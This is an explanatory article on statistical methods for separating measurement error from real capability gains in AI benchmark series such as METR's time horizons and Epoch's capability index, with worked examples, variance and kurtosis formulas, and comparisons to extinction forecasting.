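# Separating measurement noise from real progress in AI capability scores

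## What a capability score records and why its noise matters

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. Scores from successive releases are the usual evidence for how fast AI is improving, but they measure ability only indirectly. Each score depends on what the system can do, as well as on which tasks the benchmark contains, chance differences between runs, and the software through which the system worked. Some of the change in scores between releases therefore comes from the measurement. Statisticians have methods for estimating how much. They developed most of these methods for other purposes, such as tracking an aircraft from imprecise radar readings or comparing pupils who sat different exams.

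Measurement noise can mislead an analyst who uses past scores to estimate how likely a sudden large advance is. Two imprecise measurements of equally capable systems will nearly always differ, and will sometimes differ a lot. Suppose the analyst takes the differences between successive scores and finds that three releases in thirty moved the series by more than half a year's usual progress. The chance that the next release will do so then seems to be about one in ten. But this estimate treats all three jumps as real differences between systems, when noise may have produced some of them.

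*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the best measured system, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a human engineer about five hours. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. In February the estimate for a single new release, Claude Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval ranges from barely an advance to about two years of progress at the pace of 2019 to 2025. Cotra concluded that the forecast had been too low, but relied partly on other evidence, which was that the new system had solved 14 of the 19 tasks with an estimated human time above eight hours at least some of the time. Later results supported the direction of that revision. In November *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that newer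 systems could finish tasks of about a working week, although the set of tasks had changed in the meantime.

### Two published series

Cotra's figures come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A system's 50% time horizon is how long humans take to complete tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the system's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. The horizon measures task difficulty, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading it as how long a system can work alone. Because horizons grow by multiplication, it is better to analyze their base-2 logarithm, which rises by one with each doubling.

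The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a capability index, meaning that it gives each system a single number. A statistical model estimates that number from scores on many benchmarks (41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*). The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets it by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In data from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best scores had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year before that. September 2024 was when the first reasoning models appeared, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

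Analysts usually reduce capability scores to a frontier series, the sequence of releases that scored higher than every earlier release. This series tends to overstate capability, because a release is more likely to set a record when its measurement error is positive.

### The two equations

Write y(t) for the score of release t and x(t) for the capability behind it. Two equations connect them:

y(t) = x(t) + e(t)

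x(t) = x(t−1) + drift + w(t)

In the upper equation, a score is capability plus an error. In the lower one, capability is its level at the previous release plus a usual change, called the drift, and an irregular change. Hamaker and Berkhout (2025), in *State-space model*, call these the measurement equation and the transition equation. Their general form allows several observed variables, several latent ones, and coefficients that link them. The pair above is roughly the simplest useful case.

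Latent capability, x, is the unobserved quantity that the score is taken to measure. For example, GPT-5.5 Pro's published score of 161.71 is an estimate of its true position on the ECI scale. Measurement error, e, is the observed score minus latent capability, so if the true position were 160, the error would be +1.71. Process variation, w, is real, irregular variation in latent capability from one step to the next, as when a training method works better than its designers expected and the new system improves by a point more than usual. The technical literature calls w "process noise", which is an unfortunate name here because w is part of the progress that the analyst wants to measure.

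Suppose a developer releases five systems a year and the drift is 2 points per release, or 10 points a year.

| Release | Latent capability x | Error e | Score y | True increment | Observed increment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −1 | 99 | | |
| B | 103 | +2 | 105 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 105 | 0 | 105 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 106 | −1 | 105 | 1 | 0 |

An increment is the change in a series from one release or period to the next; the latent series has an increment of 3 points between A and B. Anyone who saw only the scores would report a breakthrough at B and then a stall. In fact capability rose at every step and by similar amounts. Subtracting one score from the next shows where the false story comes from:

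y(t) − y(t−1) = drift + w(t) + e(t) − e(t−1)

Each observed increment contains the errors of both scores it compares. Each error enters two successive increments with opposite signs, so the +2 error at B raises the step into B by 2 and lowers the step out of it by 2. Process variation, by contrast, persists, because a real gain stays in x and every later release builds on it. This difference lets an analyst separate e from w even with only one score per release. Hamaker and Berkhout note that the separation works only under certain assumptions, an important one being that the errors of different releases are independent.

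METR's own re-measurements show how that can fail. For *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, switched to new testing software and re-estimated the horizons of 14 systems. The horizon of one GPT-4 version fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and that of GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. The gap between the two grew from about 4.0 doublings to 5.9, although neither system had changed. Estimates generally fell for older systems and rose for recent ones, so the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR attributes most of the changes to the different tasks and to random variation between runs. It also thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. If so, part of the shift is a change in what x means, which no estimate of e will capture.

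### Describing the increments

A jump is an increment larger than a stated threshold. The threshold is best stated in years of progress at the earlier trend, because the same number of points can represent different amounts of time. On the ECI frontier, OpenAI's o1 scored 6.03 points above o1-mini, which is a year of progress at the old rate of 6 points a year but only about five months at the later rate of 14. In the invented series, half a year of progress is 5 points. With that threshold, the observed increment at B is a jump but the true increment is not.

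Three further quantities describe a whole set of increments. The ECI's reasoning-model frontier, for example, has thirteen releases, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and therefore twelve increments, which average 2.15 points.

Variance is the average squared distance of the increments from their mean. For these twelve it is about 2.4, which gives a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Excess kurtosis measures how much more weight a distribution has in its tails than a normal distribution. It is zero for a normal distribution and about 1.5 here, which suggests heavier tails. Tail probability is the probability that an increment exceeds the jump threshold. One of the twelve increments exceeds a threshold of 5 points, so the naive estimate is 8%.

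All three figures depend heavily on the step from o1-mini to o1. Without it, the variance falls to about 1.0, the excess kurtosis to about −1.3 and the tail probability to zero. The increments also cover unequal lengths of time, since the releases came between 16 and 104 days apart. Even if every score were exact, a dozen increments would be little evidence about rare events.

They are not exact. The intervals that Epoch AI gives for o1-mini and o1 do not overlap, so error is an unlikely explanation for most of that step. The next largest increment is less secure. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.55, with a 90% interval from 156.10 to 161.24, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.71, with an interval from 158.95 to 164.88. If the two errors were independent and roughly normal, their difference would have a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, against an observed increment of 3.16. (The errors are probably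 not independent, because the model estimates both scores jointly and from many of the same benchmarks. The true figure could well be smaller.)

Small errors can greatly distort a tail probability. If w in the invented series is normal with a standard deviation of 1 point, true increments exceed 5 points about once in 740 releases. If every score also has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1 point, observed increments exceed 5 points about once in 24 releases. An analyst who counted jumps in the scores would therefore overstate the frequency of true jumps of that size about thirtyfold. Independent error also increases the variance of the increments, but it can raise or lower their excess kurtosis, depending on the shape of the errors.

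### Error on either side of a regression

The errors discussed so far are in the outcome. An analyst who fits a line to scores by release date knows the dates exactly, but the scores contain error. These errors make the slope less certain, but they don't bias it unless they are correlated with release date, as the shifts in METR's estimates were.

Error in an explanatory variable causes a different problem. If an analyst fits scores against the computing power used in training, which for many systems is an estimate, the errors spread the points horizontally. In the standard case this makes the fitted line too flat, so computing power appears to matter less than it does. More data will not correct this. The time horizon has a similar problem because it depends on human completion times for tasks, which METR's analysis treats as known. Of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take people eight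 hours or more, METR had timed people on only five. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the calculation and found that the confidence intervals of the horizons widened by 14%, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The trend in this series therefore looks more robust than the individual points, but this is of little help in assessing jumps, which are differences between individual points.

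Four methods deal with these problems. A state-space model, which is the pair of equations above with its unknowns estimated, separates the movement of a series into process variation and measurement error. A hierarchical Bayesian model estimates many related quantities together, such as the capability of every system and the noise of every benchmark, and gives a probability distribution for each. An errors-in-variables correction adjusts a regression for error in its explanatory variable. Deconvolution estimates the distribution of true increments from the distribution of observed ones, given what the analyst knows about the errors.

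### Capability as one number

Treating x as a single number is an assumption, which Epoch AI states openly for its index, the ECI, and calls over-simplified. Recent findings support that description. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six systems on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds open-ended tasks to the usual checkable ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A system can evidently gain a lot in coding and little in judgment. A single number then records some average of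 the two, with weights that depend on which benchmarks were included.

Even when a single number summarizes capability well enough, the spacing of its scale is partly a choice. The essay *General capability* compares the ECI with IQ, where the steps from 85 to 100 and from 115 to 130 are equal only because the model defines them that way. Time horizons have a more tangible unit, but Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that equal multiples of human time do not correspond to equal increases in difficulty for AI systems. On METR's tasks, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A release that crossed that range could show a large jump on METR's plot even if its underlying ability rose only modestly. Correcting for measurement error would not remove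 the jump, because it comes from the scale.

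## What measurement error does to the size and shape of apparent jumps

Independent errors usually make large jumps look more frequent than they are, sometimes by a factor of thousands. An analyst who looks only at excess kurtosis can miss this distortion, or conclude that progress has heavy tails when it doesn't.

### Variance and the correlation between neighbors

An observed increment is drift + w(t) + e(t) − e(t−1). Suppose that process variation has variance σw², that every error has variance σe², and that all these terms are independent of one another. The drift is constant, so it adds nothing to the variance. Variances of independent terms add, and a term adds the same variance whether its sign is plus or minus. Therefore:

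variance of observed increments = σw² + 2σe²

Because each error enters two successive increments with opposite signs, neighboring increments have a covariance of −σe². Dividing by the variance gives:

correlation of neighboring increments = −σe² / (σw² + 2σe²)

The correlation between adjacent increments is zero when there is no measurement error and approaches −1/2 as error accounts for all the variation. Increments further apart share no measurement error, so they are uncorrelated. *Confidence Intervals for Extinction Risk* (Hakoyama, 2025) uses the same identities for animal counts, with the logarithm of population size in place of capability.

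The invented series has a drift of 2 points per release. If σw and σe are both 1 point and the distributions are normal, the observed increments have a variance of 3, only a third of which comes from real progress, and the correlation between successive increments is −1/3. If an observed increment exceeds the drift by 3 points, then on average 1 of those points comes from process variation, 1 from a positive error in the new score, and 1 from a negative error in the old score. The next increment will fall short of the drift by 1 point on average, because the positive error in the new score is subtracted from it. A breakthrough followed by a stall, like the one at release B, is therefore typical of noisy scores.

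The negative correlation is a useful sign of measurement error, but short series rarely show it clearly. When the true correlation is zero, an estimate from n increments has a standard error of roughly 1/√n, which is 0.29 for the twelve increments of the ECI's reasoning-model frontier. An estimate of −1/3 would need about 36 increments to be two standard errors from zero. The same problem arises in ecology, where *Population assessment using multivariate time‐series analysis*, a study of rockfish, warns that separating the two variances can be difficult with a single series. A frontier series also omits every release that failed to set a record, which removes the negative increments. The formulas describe a series of all releases, so they no longer hold exactly for a frontier series.

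### How often a large change appears

In this example, process variation moves capability more than 3 points from the drift, in either direction, with a probability of 0.27%. The observed increments have a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.73 points, so they pass the same limit with a probability of about 8.3%. (The earlier comparison of once in 740 releases with once in 24 counted only the upward half of these changes.) The exaggeration grows quickly with the size of the change:

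| Distance from the drift, more than | True probability | Probability in the scores | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 31.7% | 56.4% | 1.8 |
| 2 points | 4.6% | 24.8% | 5.5 |
| 3 points | 0.27% | 8.3% | 31 |
| 4 points | 0.0063% | 2.1% | 330 |
| 5 points | 0.00006% | 0.39% | 6,800 |

The ratio grows because the tails of a normal distribution thin out quickly, so widening the distribution makes large jumps much more likely. Excess kurtosis is still zero in both columns, since a sum of independent normal variables is itself normal. An analyst who tested the raw increments for heavy tails would find none, and might wrongly conclude that the tail probabilities were safe to use.

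The result also depends on how the analyst defines the threshold. Suppose a jump means a change of more than three standard deviations, with the standard deviation calculated from the same scores. Its probability is then 0.27% with or without error, because error widens the threshold and the distribution by the same proportion. But three observed standard deviations are 5.2 points, and a true change that large has a probability of about one in five million. The 0.27% is correct for a normal distribution but far too high as the probability that capability changes by 5.2 points. A threshold stated in years of progress at the earlier trend is a fixed number of points, so error raises the probability of crossing it.

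In the example, measurement error pulls the probability of exceeding a threshold toward one half, so it raises probabilities below one half and lowers those above it. True increments are positive 97.7% of the time, but observed increments are positive only 87.6% of the time. Scores would therefore decline at about one release in eight, although capability declines at about one in 44.

### When error raises kurtosis and when it lowers it

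Kurtosis depends on the average fourth power of the increments. Write n for the combined error e(t) − e(t−1), and measure w and n from their means. If the two are independent, the fourth moment of their sum is:

E[(w + n)⁴] = E[w⁴] + 6E[w²]E[n²] + E[n⁴]

Hall and Lahiri (2008), in *Estimation of Distributions, Moments and Quantiles in Deconvolution Problems*, give the general version of this relation for symmetric errors. Because of the middle term, fourth moments do not simply add. The fourth cumulant avoids this problem. It is the fourth moment minus three times the squared variance, and the middle term cancels because 3(E[w²] + E[n²])² contains the same term. In the example, the fourth moment is 3 + 12 + 12 = 27 and three times the squared variance is also 27, so the fourth cumulant is zero.

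Cumulants of every order add in this way. The nth cumulant of X is the coefficient of s^n/n! in the power series for log E[exp(sX)]. When X is a sum of independent variables, that expectation is the product of the expectations for each variable, so its logarithm is a sum.

Excess kurtosis is the fourth cumulant divided by the squared variance. Let κw be the excess kurtosis of process variation and κe that of the errors. A variable with variance σ² and excess kurtosis κ has a fourth cumulant of κσ⁴, and changing its sign makes no difference to a fourth power. So:

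excess kurtosis of observed increments = (κwσw⁴ + 2κeσe⁴) / (σw² + 2σe²)²

The third cumulant, which measures skewness, changes sign when an error is subtracted, so the third cumulants of successive errors cancel if the errors have the same distribution. Independent error of this kind can dilute skewness but not create it. If progress consisted of many small gains and a few very large ones, the scores would make it look more symmetric than it was.

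The first case is heavy-tailed progress with normal error. If κw is 6 and both standard deviations are still 1 point, the observed changes have an excess kurtosis of 6/9, or 0.67, so error hides most of the heavy tails. But error also makes large changes, measured in points, more common. If w follows Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has an excess kurtosis of 6, scaled to a variance of 1, the probability of a change of more than 3 points is about 1.2% for true changes and 8.1% for observed changes. The comparison reverses when each type of change is measured in its own standard deviation. The probability of a change of more than three standard deviations is still 1.2% for true changes, but about 0.5% for observed changes.

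For this distribution, the exaggeration also shrinks as the threshold rises. The true probability of a change beyond 8 points is about 0.015% and the observed probability is about 0.025%, a ratio of only 1.7. If progress has much heavier tails than error, nearly all extremely large observed changes are real, and ignoring the error barely affects estimates of their frequency. If progress is normally distributed, the exaggeration grows with the threshold, as the table showed. An analyst therefore needs some assumption about the distribution of true progress to judge how much the error matters for the largest jumps.

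Conversely, heavy-tailed error can make normally distributed progress look heavy-tailed. With κe at 6 and κw at zero, the formula gives an excess kurtosis of 12/9, or 1.33, all of it from measurement error. Occasional bad evaluations would be enough to produce this, even with no breakthroughs in the series.

When progress already has positive excess kurtosis, error raises it further only if:

κe > 2κw(1 + σw²/σe²)

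When errors and progress have equal variances, the errors raise the kurtosis of the series only if their excess kurtosis is more than four times that of progress. If the error variance is a quarter of the progress variance, their excess kurtosis must be more than ten times as large. Moderately heavy-tailed errors will therefore usually lower the kurtosis of a series whose real progress is heavy-tailed, even though the same errors would create excess kurtosis if progress were normally distributed.

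Errors can be normal for every release and still produce heavy tails if some scores are much more precise than others. Suppose that σw remains 1 and that half the scores have an error variance of 0.25 and half a variance of 4. If each increment compares two equally precise scores, half the increments have a variance of 1.5 and half a variance of 9. The pooled increments have an excess kurtosis of about 1.5, because most of the large changes come from the imprecise half. If precision instead varies independently from one score to the next, the excess kurtosis is about 0.77, which matches the formula. The formula fails in the first case because neighboring errors are not independent. The errors themselves are uncorrelated, but their sizes are correlated.

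Real capability estimates can vary more in precision than this. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, fitted one capability scale to the benchmark scores of 782 models to measure how fast AI prices were falling at constant quality. The standard errors ranged from 0.033 to 3.337 on that scale, with a median of 0.135. Pooling increments from such estimates would mix precisely measured changes with changes that are hardly measured.

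The twelve ECI increments have an excess kurtosis of about 1.5. Normally distributed progress, measured with varying precision, could produce the same figure, so the only evidence here that suggests a real jump is the intervals around the scores of o1-mini and o1.

### Scaling short steps up to a year

Forecasters often want the variance of progress over a year but have measured changes over shorter periods. If progress in each period is independent of progress in the others, they can multiply the variance for one period by the number of periods in a year. If they calculate that variance from raw scores, they also multiply the variance from measurement error.

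Suppose the example has four steps a year. The true annual variance is 4 × 1 = 4. The difference between two scores a year apart has a variance of 6, because the errors in between cancel, leaving only the first and last. Multiplying the observed variance of one step by four gives 12. The probability that the true annual change is more than 6 points from the trend is 0.27%. The estimate of that probability is 1.4% using the variance of year-on-year score differences, and 8.3% using the scaled-up variance.

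More frequent measurement makes the problem worse. Hakoyama shows that with scores τ years apart, the naive estimate of annual variance is too high by about 2σe²/τ. If the true annual variance is still 4 and the error is the same, monthly scores would give an estimate of 28. An analyst who switched from quarterly to monthly scores would more than double the estimate, and the whole increase would come from measurement error.

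Year-on-year differences reduce the distortion but leave few observations. Another remedy is to add the covariances between increments to their variances. In the example, each step has a variance of 3 and a covariance of −1 with the step on either side, so the true variance per step is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. This sum, called the long-run variance, removes independent error without a separate estimate of σe, but few capability series have enough increments to estimate the covariances.

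### Errors that successive releases share

Scores on the same benchmark are rarely independent. If the questions happen to suit current systems, two successive releases will both score too high, and subtraction removes the part that they share. With a correlation of ρ between the two errors, the variance of the observed increment becomes:

σw² + 2σe²(1 − ρ)

Survey statisticians make the same adjustment. *Dynamic Mini Max Design and Sequential HB Inference for Repeated Surveys* (2026) includes a covariance term in the error variance of a change between two survey waves. When the correlation is zero, this variance is just the sum of the two waves' error variances.

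Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the effect for more than a hundred thousand pairs of AI models that had answered the same questions. On many benchmarks, the error variance of the difference between two models was about the same as that of one model's score. Independent errors would have made it twice as large, so about half of the variance cancels, and ρ is about one half. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the standard error of the difference between two models that each solve about half the problems is about 6 percentage points if the analyst treats the scores as independent, and about 4 if the analyst compares the models problem by problem.

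In the running example, a ρ of one half lowers the observed variance from 3 to 2 and the probability of a change larger than 3 points from 8.3% to 3.4%, which is still more than twelve times the true figure. Formulas for independent errors would overcorrect such a series, because they would subtract error that had already canceled. An analyst would make this mistake by adding the squares of published standard errors for single systems.

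An error cancels out of a jump only if both releases carry it. Suppose a benchmark's questions leak into the training data of one generation of systems and all later ones. Scores then rise at the first contaminated release and stay high, with no compensating fall. This looks exactly like real progress, and neither the neighbor correlation nor the long-run variance will reveal the error.

Zhu found signs consistent with such contamination in six of the ten benchmarks that tie older and newer models to the common scale. Refitting the scale without those six hardly changed the ranking of the models (rank correlation 0.998). But it changed the distances between them enough that, under one standard correction for measurement error, the estimated annual fall in the logarithm of quality-adjusted prices shrank from 0.75 to 0.35. Jumps are distances between models, so agreement between rankings is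 poor evidence that two scales would show the same jumps.

### Evidence from extinction forecasts

Conservation biologists have tested what happens when forecasters ignore measurement error. They estimate the drift and variance of a population from yearly counts, then calculate the probability that it will fall below some low level. On a logarithmic scale, their model has the same two equations as the one for capability scores. The counts are often very poor, and ignoring their error inflates the estimated variance, which makes a steep decline look more likely than it is.

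In *Estimating risks in declining populations with poor data*, Holmes (2001) simulated twenty-year histories of salmon, sea turtles and petrels and added large counting errors. Using the noisy counts directly overstated the variance by a median of 2,500% to 11,000%, depending on the species and the type of error. Part of the excess came from counting only some ages or life stages, such as spawning fish, rather than from counting errors. The petrel results separate the two causes best, because the variance estimate was unbiased without counting error and 4,300% to 6,900% too high with it.

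Holmes also tried estimating the process variance from changes over several intervals. The observed variance of a change over h steps is hσw² + 2σe², which gives 3, 4, 5 and 6 for one to four steps in the running example. A line through these values has a slope of 1, which is the process variance, and measurement error raises the line without changing its slope. Holmes first summed several consecutive counts to filter out some of the noise. This method still overstated the process variance, but by a median of 35% to 500%.

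Holmes and Fagan (2002), in *Validating Population Viability Analysis for Corrupted Data Sets*, then tested both methods on 189 long series of salmon and steelhead counts from the western United States, based on egg nests, carcasses and fish passing dams. They estimated each population's drift and variance from twenty years of counts, predicted how many populations would fall below various fractions of their starting level, and compared the predictions with the declines in the following years. The standard method, which treats all variation in the counts as real, overestimated the process variance and misjudged the frequency of declines. The slope method's predictions closely matched the declines over the next ten years but began to diverge from them over twenty, partly because errors in the estimated drift build up with time.

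The salmon study is good evidence that the distortion occurs in practice and that a correction can remove much of it, but it does not show that the same correction would work for AI. Holmes and Fagan had many long series from similar populations, whereas an analyst of frontier AI has a few short, overlapping series. Their method also did worst for rapidly growing populations, whose growth slowed after the period used for estimation, and the drift could also change for AI.

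Hakoyama gives a case where correcting for measurement error makes no practical difference. In one set of simulations, the true probability of extinction within a century was about 6 × 10⁻³⁶. With an error variance equal to the annual process variance and sixty yearly changes, the naive method gave a median estimate of 2 × 10⁻¹³, more than twenty orders of magnitude too high. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 3% of the time. Both probabilities are effectively zero, however, and the population's official threat category would be the same. A state-space model largely corrected the estimate, although its intervals contained the true value only 59% of the time.

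The same held for real data on the Japanese eel. Hakoyama estimated its extinction risk from two 64-year harvest series. The risk was far below the lowest threshold for a threatened category, a 10% probability of extinction within a century, whether or not the calculation allowed for error. Estimates of jumps in AI capability are less likely to be so far from the threshold for a decision. In the running example, a forecaster who prepares for any change with a probability above 1% would prepare based on the raw scores, which give 8.3%, but not based on the true probability of 0.27%.

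## Measuring the noise in a capability score

A short series of scores gives a poor estimate of its own measurement error. Before fitting any trend, an analyst should instead estimate σe from the evaluations behind the scores, which contain a result for every question or task. Analysts usually start with the error caused by the limited number of questions.

### A finite set of questions

Suppose a system answers a share s of N questions correctly, and the questions are a random sample from a larger pool. The binomial standard error of s is:

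standard error = √[s(1 − s)/N]

GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test, has 198 questions, so a score of 77% has a standard error of √(0.77 × 0.23/198), or 3.0 percentage points. Epoch AI ran one model on this test with different prompts and temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words). The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but with so few questions the differences were not statistically significant. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which a system must fix problems in real software, so a score of 50% has a standard error of 2.2 points.

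Wang divides this error into data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from a system's ability to answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly in one half of a 100-question test and a 10% chance in the other half. Its score has a standard deviation of 3 points between runs on the same questions. The choice of questions contributes an error of 4 points. The total error is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points, which equals the binomial standard error for 100 questions at 50% accuracy.

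An analyst who estimated the error only by rerunning the test would measure the 3 points of prediction noise and miss the data noise, which is larger. Averaging nine runs would reduce the total error only to 4.1 points. Averaging helps more when the analyst compares two releases on the same questions, because much of the data noise then cancels. Wang found that most of the remaining noise is usually prediction noise.

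The binomial formula also assumes that the questions are unrelated. If questions come in clusters of m and results within a cluster have a correlation of ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families, about 2.9 tasks each. With a correlation of 0.5 within families, the standard error of a 50% success rate would rise from 3.3 points to 4.6. If tasks in the same family always succeeded or failed together, the standard error would be at least 5.6 points.

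When clusters differ in size, as real ones do, the analyst can add up each cluster's deviations from the overall mean score, square each total, sum the squares and divide by N² to get the variance of the mean. Nguyen and Fithian similarly used the task family rather than the task as the unit for their confidence intervals when they compared ways of estimating METR's horizons.

### Repeated runs

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) is the largest study of run-to-run variation. It tested three models, each with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) and at two temperatures. Each combination was run ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The standard deviation between runs was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, and the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores varied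 even at a temperature of zero, which should make a model deterministic. Small numerical differences in the software and hardware made attempts diverge, often within the first few percent of the text.

One of these agents solved 63.5% of the tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. Its binomial standard error is 2.2 points, so variation between runs accounts for only about a quarter of the total variance. Averaging out even that quarter takes many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a power analysis of the same experiment, which found that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and a 1-point gain about 36.

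Run-to-run variation differs greatly between agent benchmarks. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) reports three runs for each of eight agents tasked with making programs faster. *AgentLens* (2026) covers five runs of one mid-range model on coding scenarios. *AgentSWE* (2026) includes four or five evaluations of an unchanged agent on each of five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Runs | Standard deviation between runs (points) | Source |
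|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 10 | 0.7–1.8 | Bjarnason and colleagues |
| Accelerate Bench | 3 | 0.6–3.9 | *Accelerate Bench* |
| AgentLens quality index | 5 | 0.9 | *AgentLens* |
| τ³ | 5 | 4.5 | *AgentSWE* |
| OSWorld | 5 | 7.8 | *AgentSWE* |
| BrowseComp | 4 | 10.4 | *AgentSWE* |
| TerminalBench | 5 | 14.5 | *AgentSWE* |
| PinchBench | 5 | 20.8 | *AgentSWE* |

These figures are rough. If the errors are normally distributed, an estimate of 14.5 from five runs is compatible with a true standard deviation from about 9 to 42. It would be unwise to apply such an estimate to another benchmark, or even to another agent on the same one.

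### Why repeated runs of one task are not independent

METR runs each system several times on the same task. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of these sets of runs, every run had the same outcome. If the runs had been independent, with the success rates that a standard fit to METR's data predicts, this would have happened in only about 60% of the sets.

This is because the fit gives a system the same chance of success on every task of a given length, but the system can do some of these tasks almost every time and others almost never. Runs on the same task may well be independent once we know the system's real chance on that task. But we know only the average for similar tasks, and relative to that average the runs tend to succeed or fail together.

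The SWE-bench experiment shows the same pattern. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it would solve 52.9% of the tasks at least once and 15.5% every time, so all five attempts would have the same result on 62.6% of the tasks. If its chance of success were 34.4% on every task, all five would have the same result on only 12.6%.

If runs of the same task have a correlation of ρ, then K runs contain as much information as K/[1 + (K − 1)ρ] independent runs. With a correlation of 0.5, six runs are equivalent to 1.7 independent runs, and no number of runs is equivalent to more than two. An analyst with six runs on each of 228 tasks might treat them as 1,368 independent trials and calculate a standard error of 1.4 points for a score of 50%. Allowing for a correlation of 0.5 raises the standard error to 2.5 points, before any correction for task families.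 Nguyen and Fithian estimate a correlation of this kind as part of their model, which then gives less weight to tasks that a system attempted many times.

### Test software and settings

An agent's benchmark score depends partly on the computer it runs on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the same Claude model scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with unlimited memory and processing power than under strict limits. Up to about three times the specified resources, the extra capacity mostly prevented crashes, and the score did not change significantly. Beyond that, the agent could use previously impossible approaches, so the benchmark was no longer measuring quite the same ability. A similar test on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, found a difference of only 1.54 points between the normal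 amount of memory and five times as much.

The scaffold often matters more. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI reports differences of up to 11 points between scaffolds for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found a difference of up to 29.9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 between two scaffolds running the same OpenAI model. A larger budget for each task closed the gap, so the slower scaffold had apparently been running out of time. Simple question-and-answer tests seem less sensitive. Epoch AI found that most developers' own GPQA scores agreed closely with its independent runs.

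How much of this belongs in σe depends on how the series was made. If one evaluator used the same setup for every release, most of the effect cancels in the increments. If each score comes from a different setup, differences between setups add to the error. If the setup is equally likely to put a score anywhere in an 11-point range, it adds a standard deviation of 3.2 points. Combining this with the binomial error of 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified gives a total of 3.9 points. Developers probably choose setups that suit their own systems, which would also make the scores too high on average.

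A change of settings partway through a series is more dangerous. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the change log for a set of very hard mathematics problems, records that in November 2025 the evaluators gave models ten times as many tokens (units of text) to work with and reran only some recent, high-performing models. Any benefit from the larger budget would appear only in the newer part of the series, where it would look like faster progress.

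### Graders and answer keys

Let f be the probability that the grader rejects a correct answer, and g the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The expected score is then s(1 − f) + (1 − s)g, and the analyst can recover the true share of correct answers:

s = (observed score − g)/(1 − f − g)

Grading errors therefore shrink every true increment to 1 − f − g times its size. Dividing the measured increments by 1 − f − g restores their size but also magnifies all the other errors.

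Epoch AI makes a simple correction of this kind for version 1 of FrontierMath's main set, where 43% of the problems had errors. It rescales the scores so that the highest attainable score is 100%. This amounts to dividing by 0.57, which also multiplies the standard error by 1.75. Repairing the questions is a better remedy. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the June 2026 version corrected 135 problems across the whole benchmark and removed another 12.

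Rescaling assumes that no system passes a defective question, and that assumption can be badly wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286. Researchers working with AI agents then judged 200 broken, while experienced engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall. Yet the best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks, so they must have passed many broken ones. Rescaling that score by dividing it by 0.7 would give 115%. Some tests were too strict, but others were so lenient that incomplete work could pass.

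Audits can also introduce bias. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine six benchmarks. On four of them, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. In the three sets drawn from public sources, they attributed 148 of 152 such failures to the grader or the question. After the audit, the model's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. Removing questions a model failed automatically raises its score, and by reviewing only failures, the physicists could not find wrong answers that the grader had accepted. The result for CMT-Benchmark, on condensed matter physics, is more convincing because Ansari and colleagues kept 49 of the 50 questions and the same grading method. The score on that benchmark rose from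 61.0% to 87.2%.

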